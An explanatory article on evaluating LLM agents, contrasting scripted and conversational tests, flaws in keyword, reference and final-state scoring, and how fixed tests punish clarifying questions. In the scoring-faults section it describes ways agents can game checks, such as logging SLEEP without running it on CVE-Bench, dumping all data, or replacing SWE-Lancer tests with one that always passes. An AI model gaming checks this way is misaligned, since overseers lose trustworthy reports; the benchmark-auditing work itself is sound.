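# Evaluating LLM agents through conversation with an examiner and a judge

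## Testing an agent as a function and testing it in conversation

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do next and other software carries it out. Examples include customer service bots, coding assistants and programs that analyse data on request. A language model on its own only turns text into text, so developers wrap it in a harness, the program that passes it instructions, runs the actions it selects and returns the results. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and harness together. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes the same point.

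Many agents hold conversations with the people they work for. An examiner can test such an agent by presenting a task and answering the agent's questions, after which a judge decides whether the result is right. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *TaskWeaver* for the agent framework of the same name, which they built at Microsoft for data analysis and which works by writing and running code. They were dissatisfied with the usual kind of test, which sends the agent an input and compares its output with a stored answer.

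### The parts of a test

A turn is one party's message in a conversation. During its turn, an agent may make several tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as a query to a weather service with the city set to "New York". The harness runs the program and returns the output to the model. The user normally sees only the final message. A transcript is the full record of a test conversation, including the tool calls if the tester logs them.

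A test case is a single task with a defined starting point and a criterion of success. A benchmark is a published collection of test cases with a scoring method, which lets people compare agents. The ground truth is what the tester has stored as correct, which may be an answer, a list of requirements, or the state in which the agent should leave a database. The database state matters because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists.

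*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of shop and airline customer service, includes a test case in which a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both amounts. The ground truth is one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64, that must appear in the agent's messages to her.

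### The agent as a function

A function, in mathematics, takes an input and gives an output. Liqun Li and Xu Zhang, two of the TaskWeaver researchers, observed in the blog post *How to evaluate a LLM agent?* (2024) that existing methods typically treat an agent this way. Let x be the input, f(x) the agent's output, y* the ground truth, and m a rule that compares the two and returns, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The score on one test case is then

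m(f(x), y*)

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its test cases. Language models choose their words partly at random, so f(x) can differ from run to run, and careful testers run each case several times. The picture stays the same. It also stays the same if the agent makes twenty tool calls between x and f(x), since those are internal steps as far as the test is concerned. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, use the term static evaluation for tests with fixed inputs and contrast it with interactive assessment, in which the agent engages with users.

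Testing an agent as a function is cheap, anyone can repeat the test, and every agent faces exactly the same words. But it assumes that x contains everything the agent needs to reach y*. Yao and colleagues found this assumption in the earlier agent benchmarks they reviewed, where the opening instruction supplied all the required information.

Qiao and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a test scores only an agent's first reply. Two agents receive the same question about today's weather. The first replies that it is sunny in New York. The second asks whether the user wants the weather in New York and, when the user says yes, gives the same answer. If the ground truth is "sunny" and the test looks for that word in the first reply, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0, although a user would have learned the same thing from both.

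The word search worked as intended. The second agent's first reply contains no weather information, so a human grader would not find any either. The test lacked someone to answer yes to the agent's question. The agent needs to ask because a person in Seattle might type the same words as a person in New York, so x is identical for both while y* may differ. An agent that has only x can do no better than guess, and a test of this kind rewards guessing.

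Some requests leave even less room for a lucky guess. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,620 problems that all start from a deliberately vague request. In one, the user has heard about a big game coming up and wants to know when it is. The user has four facts in mind and will reveal them if asked: the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October.

### Scripted turns

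The obvious repair is to write more than one user turn. Li and Zhang describe the resulting test as a chain of calls to a stateful function, meaning a function that remembers earlier calls. If sₖ is what the agent has stored after turn k, then each step takes the old state and the next input and produces a new state and an output:

(sₖ, yₖ) = F(sₖ₋₁, xₖ)

According to its project page, TaskWeaver keeps the chat history, the history of the code it has run, and the data in memory, so a user can load a table in one turn and ask for a chart of it in the next. A scripted test can check whether the agent still has the table.

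Although the agent's second output depends on the first input, the script's author wrote x₁, x₂ and x₃ before the test began, so the second input cannot respond to the agent's first output. In the weather example, suppose x₂ is "And tomorrow?" The agent that answered at once can carry on, but the agent that asked about New York gets no answer to its question. If the author anticipates that question and makes x₂ "Yes, New York", the first agent receives a confirmation it never asked for, and a third agent that asked whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit receives the name of a city. A branching script, with a reply ready for each expected question, is already a crude examiner and handles more of these cases, but its author has to foresee every question, and a program has to recognise each one however the agent words it.

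Several benchmarks work from scripts or recordings. Gholami and colleagues' comparison of existing tests includes ToolTalk, which plays fixed user turns from 78 annotated conversations, and ToolDial, which gives the agent the recorded history of a dialogue and scores the next step it predicts. With a recording, any question the agent would have asked earlier never enters the conversation. *One Battle After Another* (2025) grants that scripted tests allow controlled comparison, but objects that they miss how a model's earlier replies shape what follows. *TRACE Bench* (2026) rightly defines an evaluation as static if, once it has started, the follow-up questions usually do not adapt to the model's replies. Who or what wrote the items makes no difference here.

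### The agent as a policy

In a live conversation the natural description of an agent is a policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as a map from the history so far to a probability for each possible next action. Write u₁ for the examiner's opening message, a₁ for the agent's reply, u₂ for the examiner's next message and so on. Let π be the agent's policy and e the examiner's, the rule by which it picks its own messages. The probability of a whole transcript H is then a product in which the two take turns:

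P(H) = e(u₁) · π(a₁ | u₁) · e(u₂ | u₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) · …

The vertical bar means "given". *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factorisation for an agent talking with a real user. Tool calls and their results add terms to the factorisation. The agent can see these calls and results, but the examiner usually cannot. The score is J(H, y*), where J is a verdict on the transcript or on the result of the conversation.

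The two earlier kinds of test are special cases of this formula. If the exchange stops after a₁, only the agent's response to a given input remains, which is the function f with its randomness made explicit. If e ignores everything the agent writes, a₁ has no influence on u₂, and the formula describes a scripted test rather than a conversation.

In Gholami and colleagues' test, the agent can at each step call a tool, send a message to the user, or finish the current request with an answer. Sending a message would serve no purpose in a test that allows only one reply. After the first answer, a simulated user (a language model playing the customer) makes two follow-up requests based on the dialogue so far. The best of nine models resolved 69.6% of individual requests, but no model resolved all three requests in more than 39.8% of dialogues. Every model scored lower on both follow-ups than on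 the opening request. A test that ended at the first answer would not have shown this drop, though some of it may occur because the follow-ups are different kinds of questions from the opening ones.

### Whether a conversation is also a function

One could object that testing in conversation is still testing a function, made up of the agent and the examiner together. Its input is the task and a seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. If the tester fixes the task, the seed and both programs, the conversation and the verdict are determined.

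That is true, and *PEGASUS* (2013) gives the general result behind it. It shows how to convert any decision process of this type, including those with hidden information, into an equivalent one in which every step is deterministic and only the starting state is random. *EAU* (2026) takes a related approach for agents, treating the simulated user as part of the environment, alongside the tools. The tools respond deterministically, and the user responds at random.

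But the function that the objection describes is no longer the agent's. The expression m(f(x), y*) contains only the agent, the test case and the comparison rule. The conversational version also contains the examiner's rule e, and changing e can change the score substantially even when the agent stays the same. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed agent, based on GPT-5.5, on τ-bench with either real people or language models as the users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its interactions with real people. With three leading commercial models as simulated users it succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4%, and with two small pretrained models its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. The success rate therefore varied by more than 30 points with no change in the agent.

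Comparing agents is also harder in conversation. Two agents given a fixed test read the same text throughout, but in a conversation they read the same text only until their replies first differ, even with a shared random seed. The tester can still hold constant which model plays the examiner, what instructions it gets, and which facts it may reveal, and a published score means little without these details.

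An examiner can follow a clear specification and still respond wrongly to the agent. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, a shop's agent recommends one of two items to each customer, each half the time. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so half of the recorded conversations end in a purchase. Someone then trains a simulated user on those records, labelling each conversation by how it ended, and tests a new agent that always recommends the better item. With real customers, the new agent would succeed 80% of the time. The simulator still gives 50% because it reproduces the old success rate, so the test doesn't show the improvement. One remedy they propose is to condition the simulated user only on facts settled before the conversation starts, such as what the customer wants.

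### Two separate faults

The complaint about function-style tests covers two separate faults. The rule m may compare an answer with the ground truth poorly, and there may be nobody to reply to the agent. We can distinguish these faults by adding another agent to the weather example. It asks nothing and immediately answers that New York will have clear skies all day.

| Test | Replies "sunny" at once | Asks, then replies "sunny" | Replies "clear skies" at once |
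|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "sunny" in the first reply | pass | fail | fail |
| Judge reads the first reply for its meaning | pass | fail | pass |
| Examiner answers questions; search for "sunny" in the final reply | pass | pass | fail |
| Examiner answers questions; judge reads the final reply for its meaning | pass | pass | pass |

Fixing both faults takes an examiner who can answer the agent's questions and a better judge who can accept a correct answer in different words. The table assumes that both do their jobs properly. Existing benchmarks sometimes fix only one of these faults. τ-bench has a simulated user who answers questions, but it scores entirely by rule. A program compares the final database with the stored one and searches the agent's messages for strings such as "54.04".

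Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests of language models and agents. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share with some form of interaction rose from 9.5% to 28.2%, and the share that use a language model for scoring rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. A language model classified the papers, and Wang did not check the accuracy of its labels, though both increases remain under an assumed error rate of 5%. Interaction here includes feedback from a web browser or a running program, so the share of tests in which anyone can answer a question must be smaller than 28.2%. About 95% of the papers in both periods used a fixed collection of tasks or starting points, but such tests can still include live conversation. For example, τ-bench has a fixed list of 115 shop tasks, and the customer's replies depend on what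 the agent writes.

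## How keyword and reference matching works, and where it fails

Many benchmarks score agents with a fixed rule so that a program can grade thousands of runs without anyone reading them. Keyword matching checks whether the agent's output contains given words or strings. Reference matching uses any fixed rule to compare the output, or the state the agent leaves behind, with the ground truth. Both methods can reject right answers and accept wrong ones, and loosening a rule so that it rejects fewer right answers usually makes it accept more wrong ones.

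### Comparing text

The strictest rule is exact match. A program compares the agent's answer with the stored one, character by character, and returns 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. If the stored answer is "63 minutes", then "63 min", "1 hour 3 minutes" and "The trip takes 63 minutes" all score 0. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer unless the stored answer is wrong.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of extra words in *ExCyTIn-Bench*, a benchmark of cybersecurity investigations. The agent searches a company's logs with database queries and submits a short answer, such as an IP address. When the right answer was 18.27.43.343, an agent might submit "The final answer is 18.27.43.343", which an exact match rejects.

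A normalised match first rewrites both strings in a standard form. It may convert them to lower case, strip punctuation, and standardise dates and numbers, which Qiao and colleagues single out as difficult for keyword matching. Each conversion relies on an assumption. Stripping punctuation turns a reference answer of 1.5 into 15, so the wrong answer 15 passes. A date converter set to month-first order parses 03/04/2026 as March 4, so an agent that correctly meant 3 April fails.

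Some programs also try to extract the answer from a longer reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics test whose program expects the answer to start with "Answer:". If the instructions never mention the label, an agent can solve the problem and still score 0. If the instructions do state a format, Zhu and colleagues count a failure to follow it as a real failure. Wu and colleagues also stated a format, but they overlooked departures from it because they wanted to measure investigation rather than formatting. The right choice depends on how the answer will be used. An extra sentence can break a program that takes the answer as input, but a human analyst would hardly notice it.

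A substring search looks for the stored string anywhere in the output. It accepts the IP address with the extra words around it. It also accepts user1@alpineskihouse.co when the stored answer is the user name user1, another reply that Wu and colleagues wanted to count as correct. But it wrongly accepts "It is not sunny" when the stored answer is "sunny", and "There are 14 options" when the stored answer is 4. It also still rejects "Clear skies" when the stored answer is "sunny", because the wording differs.

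A regular expression is a search pattern, which gives the tester more control. A pattern can require 4 to stand alone as a number, or accept any of "sunny", "clear" and "cloudless". The tester can also make it fail when "not" comes directly before "sunny". The pattern then correctly rejects "It is not sunny but glorious", but it still wrongly accepts "It is anything but sunny".

An agent can pass a substring search by naming every possible answer, since "sunny, cloudy or rainy" contains the right keyword whatever the weather. Some of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested submitted two IP addresses, one of them right. The security experts they consulted would count this as correct, because narrowing the search to two addresses helps an analyst. They would presumably not accept a list of two hundred, but a plain substring search would accept both.

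Word-overlap scores give partial credit instead of a yes or no. The best known is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It takes the output and a reference text, and computes what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If p₁ to p₄ are those shares, then

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

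where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is a penalty below 1. Suppose the reference is "It is sunny in New York today". The wrong answer "It is rainy in New York today" has 6 of its 7 words in common with the reference, 4 of its 6 pairs, 2 of its 5 triples and 1 of its 4 sequences of four, and it scores 0.49. The right answer "Expect clear skies all day" has no words in common with the reference and scores 0.

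Dialogue researchers ran into this problem when they used machine translation scores to rate chat systems. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared such scores with human judgements of the systems' replies. The two correlated very weakly for Twitter conversations, and not at all for technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. One reason, according to *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016), is that a natural conversation allows a vast number of acceptable replies, while the score compares the system's reply only with the one a person gave. These chat systems had no task to complete, so the finding applies more to an agent's explanations and reports than to answers that are a figure or a name.

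### Comparing what code does

If the agent writes code, a tester can run it and ignore how it looks. The simplest version runs the agent's program and a reference program on the same data and compares the outputs. But two correct programs can produce different outputs. Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. The task asks for facts about the country with the smallest population. One reasonable query returns every country tied for smallest, and another returns just one of them. When there is a tie, an agent that writes one version fails if the tester stored the other as the reference.

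Comparing tables with a reference answer causes similar problems. Qiao and colleagues ran TaskWeaver on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, and examined its low scores on those that use pandas, a Python library for tables. Comparisons often failed because row labels or data types didn't match, differences that a user could easily fix and might not care about.

They also measured the effect of strictness, on a benchmark called DSEval. It runs the agent's code and the reference code, then compares their output and the variables they leave in memory. In the 2024 results, TaskWeaver with GPT-4 passed 70.79% of the problems taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The pass rate rose to 80.20% when the researchers disregarded two kinds of mismatch:

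- **Presentation errors** are nearly correct outputs in the wrong form, such as a column name without the required capital letter. Disregarding these alone gave 77.23%.
- **Intact violations** are needless changes to the original data on the way to a nearly correct answer. Disregarding these alone gave 73.76%.

Together, the two kinds of mismatch account for about a third of the recorded failures. That doesn't make 80.20% the true success rate, because a user who asked for a capital letter did not get one, and a user whose data the agent overwrote may be worse off than before. Strict matching also affects the comparison between models. Ignoring both kinds of mismatch reduced GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 33.66 to 29.21 points on the Stack Overflow problems, but increased it from 30.55 to 43.19 points on problems from the data science site Kaggle.

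A tester can run unit tests instead of comparing two programs. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. SWE-bench uses them to grade fixes for bugs reported in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code but not the tests. Its change has to pass tests that failed before the original human fix, without breaking tests that already passed.

Unit tests can be too narrow to accept a correct fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that tests in the original benchmark were often too specific. Software engineers therefore reviewed 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the problem remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve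 in 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not ask for. One test imports a function named get_annotation, which does not appear in the problem description, so an agent that fixes the bug without a function of that name fails.

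OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so about 16% of the 500 are flawed even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from a group that runs the benchmark independently, labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10%.

The tests can also be too weak. Zhu and colleagues show a faulty change to seaborn, a charting library, that passes its tests. The test for a curve-fitting function only uses data in which x and y are missing from the same rows, so it misses the error that the change produces when only one of them is missing.

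METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives an idea of how much the tests miss. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who wrote them. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Some rejections were for code quality, which the tests were not meant to check. Others were because the change did not fix the bug or broke something else.

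METR also asked maintainers about changes that the tests had rejected, and found a valid one on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI found a more serious problem, but it looked for tests that could reject a correct fix, on problems chosen for their difficulty, while METR looked for correct fixes that the tests had actually rejected. With only 27 issues in METR's sample, the true rate could be almost one in five.

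OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers and AI agents audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions left out, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

### Comparing the final state

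An agent that cancels an order or edits a file changes something outside the conversation. A final-state check, like the one in τ-bench, compares the database or files after the run with the state the tester stored, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the result.

The check rejects a correct result if several end states are acceptable and the tester stored only one. Suppose a customer will take any morning flight, and two are available at the same price. If the tester stored only the first, an agent that books the second scores 0. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the ground truth include every state a successful agent could reach, but listing them all is hard for an open-ended task.

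An incomplete check can also miss damage. Zhu and colleagues point out that OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, examines only the parts of the state that matter for the task. An agent could complete the task, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

In other cases the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that never replies also passes. For example, some τ-bench customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse and leave the database unchanged.

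Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that in seven of them a pass did not reliably mean success. They also corrected CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability. In one of its attacks, the attacker makes a database pause and infers hidden data from the delay. The benchmark checked for this attack by searching the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. The table gives the size of this and other faults.

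| Benchmark | Fault in the scoring | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The text search also accepts a dump of all the data | An agent that outputs everything scores 40% |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The text search ignores irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepts empty replies | Scores are 1.4–5.2% too high |
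| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | The rate of correct code is about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | A command in the log counts as a successful attack | Scores are 32.5% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | The checks rely on web page elements that have since changed | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

The 38% result shows that a similar score on τ-bench may mean very little. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the same tasks. The 38% does not measure how far τ-bench inflates a competent agent's score, because a competent agent would earn those passes by refusing correctly.

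Most of the faults in the table raise scores, but this may reflect how auditors look for them. Auditors can quickly expose a weak check by running an agent that does nothing, but they have to read through the failures to find correct answers that a rule rejected.

Even a perfect comparison inherits the errors in the ground truth. Drawing on corrections published by the company Arcwise, Zhu and colleagues put the share of wrong reference queries in BIRD at 11.65%. If e is this share and p is the measured pass rate, they estimate the true rate as

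(1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p)

The correction lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69.1%, and with sampling error included, its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The formula assumes that a wrong reference always reverses the verdict, which is too generous to failures because an answer that differs from a wrong reference may still be wrong. The weakest system on the list rises from 6.3% to about 16.5%, which is hard to believe. The uncertainty about the ranking is probably a better guide than the corrected scores.

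### When a rule is enough

Despite these faults, a rule takes almost no compute to run and gives the same verdict on the same result, as long as the test environment doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues note that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has tests with fixed time limits, so a correct program may fail on a slow machine.

Persuasive writing is also unlikely to get a wrong answer past a fixed scoring rule. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied with 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and a model judge accepted it. A search for "63" would have rejected that reply, however well written it was. However, in SWE-Lancer, an agent with access to the scoring files could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without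 doing any of the jobs.

In ExCyTIn-Bench, Wu and colleagues replaced string matching with GPT-4o as the judge, mainly because agents kept departing from the answer format. They then checked 163 of its evaluations by hand. The agent had submitted an answer in 132 of these, and the judge had marked 56 right and 76 wrong. The reviewers agreed with every verdict. An error rate of about 2% could still go undetected in a sample this size, and Wu and colleagues expect some errors. They attribute the agreement largely to each answer being a single string, which is easy to judge. Short answers also suit string matching, which they still consider valid for their benchmark if the agent follows a well-written answer template.

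A rule is enough when the tester can write down every acceptable result in advance and an agent is unlikely to reach one by accident. This is usually true of a refund in a database, but not of a market analysis. Before relying on a rule, testers can check that a known solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. One known solution may not be enough. The original human fix passes the get_annotation test, and only a fix by someone who had not seen the original would have revealed the problem.

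Many jobs contain both kinds of result. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints worth a set number of points. Simple Python functions score most checkpoints by inspecting files, websites or the agent's actions. In one programming task, they check whether the agent has copied a code repository, built the program and started a server. Where a result is too unstructured for a rule, a language model scores it against written criteria or a reference output. One such checkpoint, in a finance task, requires the agent to contact the right finance director to settle ambiguous questions.

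## What a fixed test does to an agent that asks a question

When an agent asks a question in a fixed test, nobody replies, and a better comparison rule cannot make up for that. Suppose two agents both ask whether the user means the weather in New York. If told yes, one would correctly answer that it is sunny, and the other would wrongly answer that it is raining. A rule or judge given only their identical questions has no basis for scoring them differently.

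When a competent agent and an incompetent one both ask a question, the tester can only choose one score for both. If a question scores 0, the competent agent fails too. If a sensible question scores 1, an agent can pass by asking sensible questions without doing any work. Half marks score the competent agent too low and the incompetent one too high.

### When an agent should ask

Suppose that a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the agent's best guess at what the user wants is right with probability p. A question costs c, which covers the user's time and annoyance, and the reply settles the matter. Guessing is then worth p on average and asking is worth 1 − c, so the agent should ask when

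p < 1 − c

If the agent's guess has a probability p of 0.6 of being right and the penalty c for asking is 0.05, guessing has an expected score of 0.60 and asking 0.95. With that penalty, the agent should guess only when it is more than 95% sure.

If a fixed test counts a question as a failure, asking is worth 0, so an agent does better to guess whenever its probability p of being right is above zero, even if it is only 1% sure. A live test can have the opposite fault. If the examiner answers every question without penalty, asking is worth 1, which is never less than p, so an agent loses nothing by checking things it already knows.

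| Situation | Value of asking | Better choice at p = 0.6 | Better choice at p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question costs 0.05 | 0.95 | Ask | Guess |
| Fixed test, a question fails | 0 | Guess | Guess |
| Live test, free answers | 1 | Ask | Ask |

Users also give wrong answers. If the reply is right with probability r and the agent always follows it, asking is worth r − c, so the agent should ask when r is greater than p + c. With the same figures, r has to exceed 0.65. Asking a user who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.85, compared with 0.60 for not asking, but asking a user who is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.55.

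An "I don't know" does less harm, because the agent can still use its own guess. If the user knows the answer with probability r and otherwise admits ignorance, the expected value of asking is r + (1 − r)p − c. The agent should then ask whenever r(1 − p) > c. Here that means r above 0.125, so the agent should ask even if the user knows the answer only one time in five.

The calculation so far treats a wrong result as no worse than no result, which is too lenient if the agent might delete the wrong folder. If a wrong guess does damage worth 1, guessing is worth p − (1 − p). For an agent that is 96% sure, that is 0.92, less than the 0.95 that asking is worth, so the agent should ask, although it should have guessed if there were no damage. Asking also helps only with what the user can tell the agent. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues,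 separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. An agent that is likely to fail even with full instructions gains less from asking.

The probability of a lucky guess can be high in practice. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at MediQ, a medical benchmark that withholds part of the patient's information. A model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60–70% of the cases correctly without the missing information. If a fixed test used those cases, a model that sensibly asked for the missing information would score 0.

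Rewards affect how agents ask questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for well-aimed questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. A developer who trains or selects agents on fixed tests is pushing them to ask less, though this study doesn't prove that such tests made today's agents reluctant to ask.

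### Cheap repairs

Running a live examiner takes effort, so testers have tried to keep the fixed test and deal with questions in some other way.

**Forbidding questions** puts all agents under the same conditions. The test then measures how well an agent guesses and works around gaps, which is reasonable if the agent will run overnight with nobody available. A test that allows questions but never answers them measures nearly the same thing, except that an agent may stop and wait. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses this way on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six vague or incomplete ones, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear or missing, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance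 with those restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

*AM-Bench* also estimates what replies would have been worth without providing any. Let C be 1 if the agent asked something during a run and 0 if not, J the result of the run, and F the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is the average of

C · (F − J)

over all runs. The estimate assumes that any question, however poor, brings back everything that was missing, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. Even on these generous terms, replies would mostly rescue unfinished work and leave most of the broken restrictions broken. Presumably an agent seldom asks about a restriction it has no reason to suspect.

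A tester can learn slightly more from an unanswered question by reading the reply that contains it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to vague queries by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. A stated assumption is useful because the user can correct it. These categories show whether the agent noticed the gap, but not whether its question would have led to a correct result.

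**Writing complete instructions** removes the need to ask, so the test measures whether the agent can do the task when told everything. But complete instructions are hard to write. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found incomplete instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, although the instructions were written from scratch and reviewed. The audit examined two of those 29 tasks closely. In both, the instructions had two coherent readings, and the reference solution followed one of them.

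Complete instructions also hide large differences between agents. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 tasks and gave the agent a tool for asking about them. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, must ask |
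|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

On the database tasks, the four models score within five points of each other when they have all the facts, but their scores spread over 34 points when they have to ask. On the programming tasks, Gemini's lead of more than 15 points disappears when the models have to ask. The sharp drop in scores is partly by design, since Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without the missing facts, and failing to get even one of those facts is enough to fail a task.

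**Sending a canned reply**, such as "use your judgment", lets an agent that asks carry on. But the reply contains no information, so the agent guesses with the same p as an agent that never asked. The reply does test whether the agent accepts a refusal to answer and gets on with the work. It can also change the task. If an agent asks whether it may delete some old files, "use your judgment" sounds like permission.

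An experiment in *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these measurements can differ. The benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as email, shopping and music. Some requests are ambiguous (the user wants to return "the shirt" and has bought several), some are impossible as stated, and in some tasks the user wants to approve a step before the agent takes it. The rest combine these problems. The same agent, based on GPT-5.5, did the tasks with a simulated user who refused to tell it anything, with one who answered relevant questions, and with all the user's information supplied at the start.

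| Tasks | User refuses to answer | User answers questions | All information at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% |
| Impossible as stated | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Approval needed | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Combined | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% |
| All | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% |

A tester who used canned refusals would report 12.8%, and one who wrote complete instructions would report 78.1%. Neither is a good estimate of the 41.8% the agent scored when it could ask questions. The middle column uses a slightly stricter standard than the others, because the agent also had to ask every necessary question to pass.

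### What an agent gains from an answer

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs, has complete instructions by design, so researchers have removed some of the information to see whether agents can recover it by asking questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten every bug report to a summary without most of the detail. They gave agents the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report and knew which files needed changing. If the agent asked for something the user did not have, the user said so. The researchers had to require questions in the third condition because the models otherwise hardly ever asked any.

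All six models fixed more bugs when they could ask the user questions than with the summary alone, a relative gain of up to 74%, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The gain might be smaller with real users, whose vague reports contain more code snippets and error messages than these summaries did. But Qwen 3 Coder filled some gaps in the summaries from its own knowledge, which raised its summary-only score and made asking look less useful than it would be on an unfamiliar bug.

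The harness matters here as well as the model. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, also used shortened reports from SWE-bench Verified. They built a multi-agent system that separates finding missing information from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fixed 69.4% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent using the same model. It asked few questions about simple bugs and more about complicated ones.

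### Whether a question was needed

A tester can score an agent's questions as well as its final result. Testing whether the agent asks at the right times requires some cases where a question is necessary and some where it is not. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) creates such pairs by deleting the object or the place from a household command, which leaves something like "put a mug somewhere". The agent can then make a mistake by asking a needless question or by failing to ask a necessary one.

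Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured both by randomly giving agents either the full bug report or the summary and letting them decide whether to ask questions. They also varied the instructions, telling agents either that they could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral version) or that asking was critical to success (the strong version).

| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
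|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
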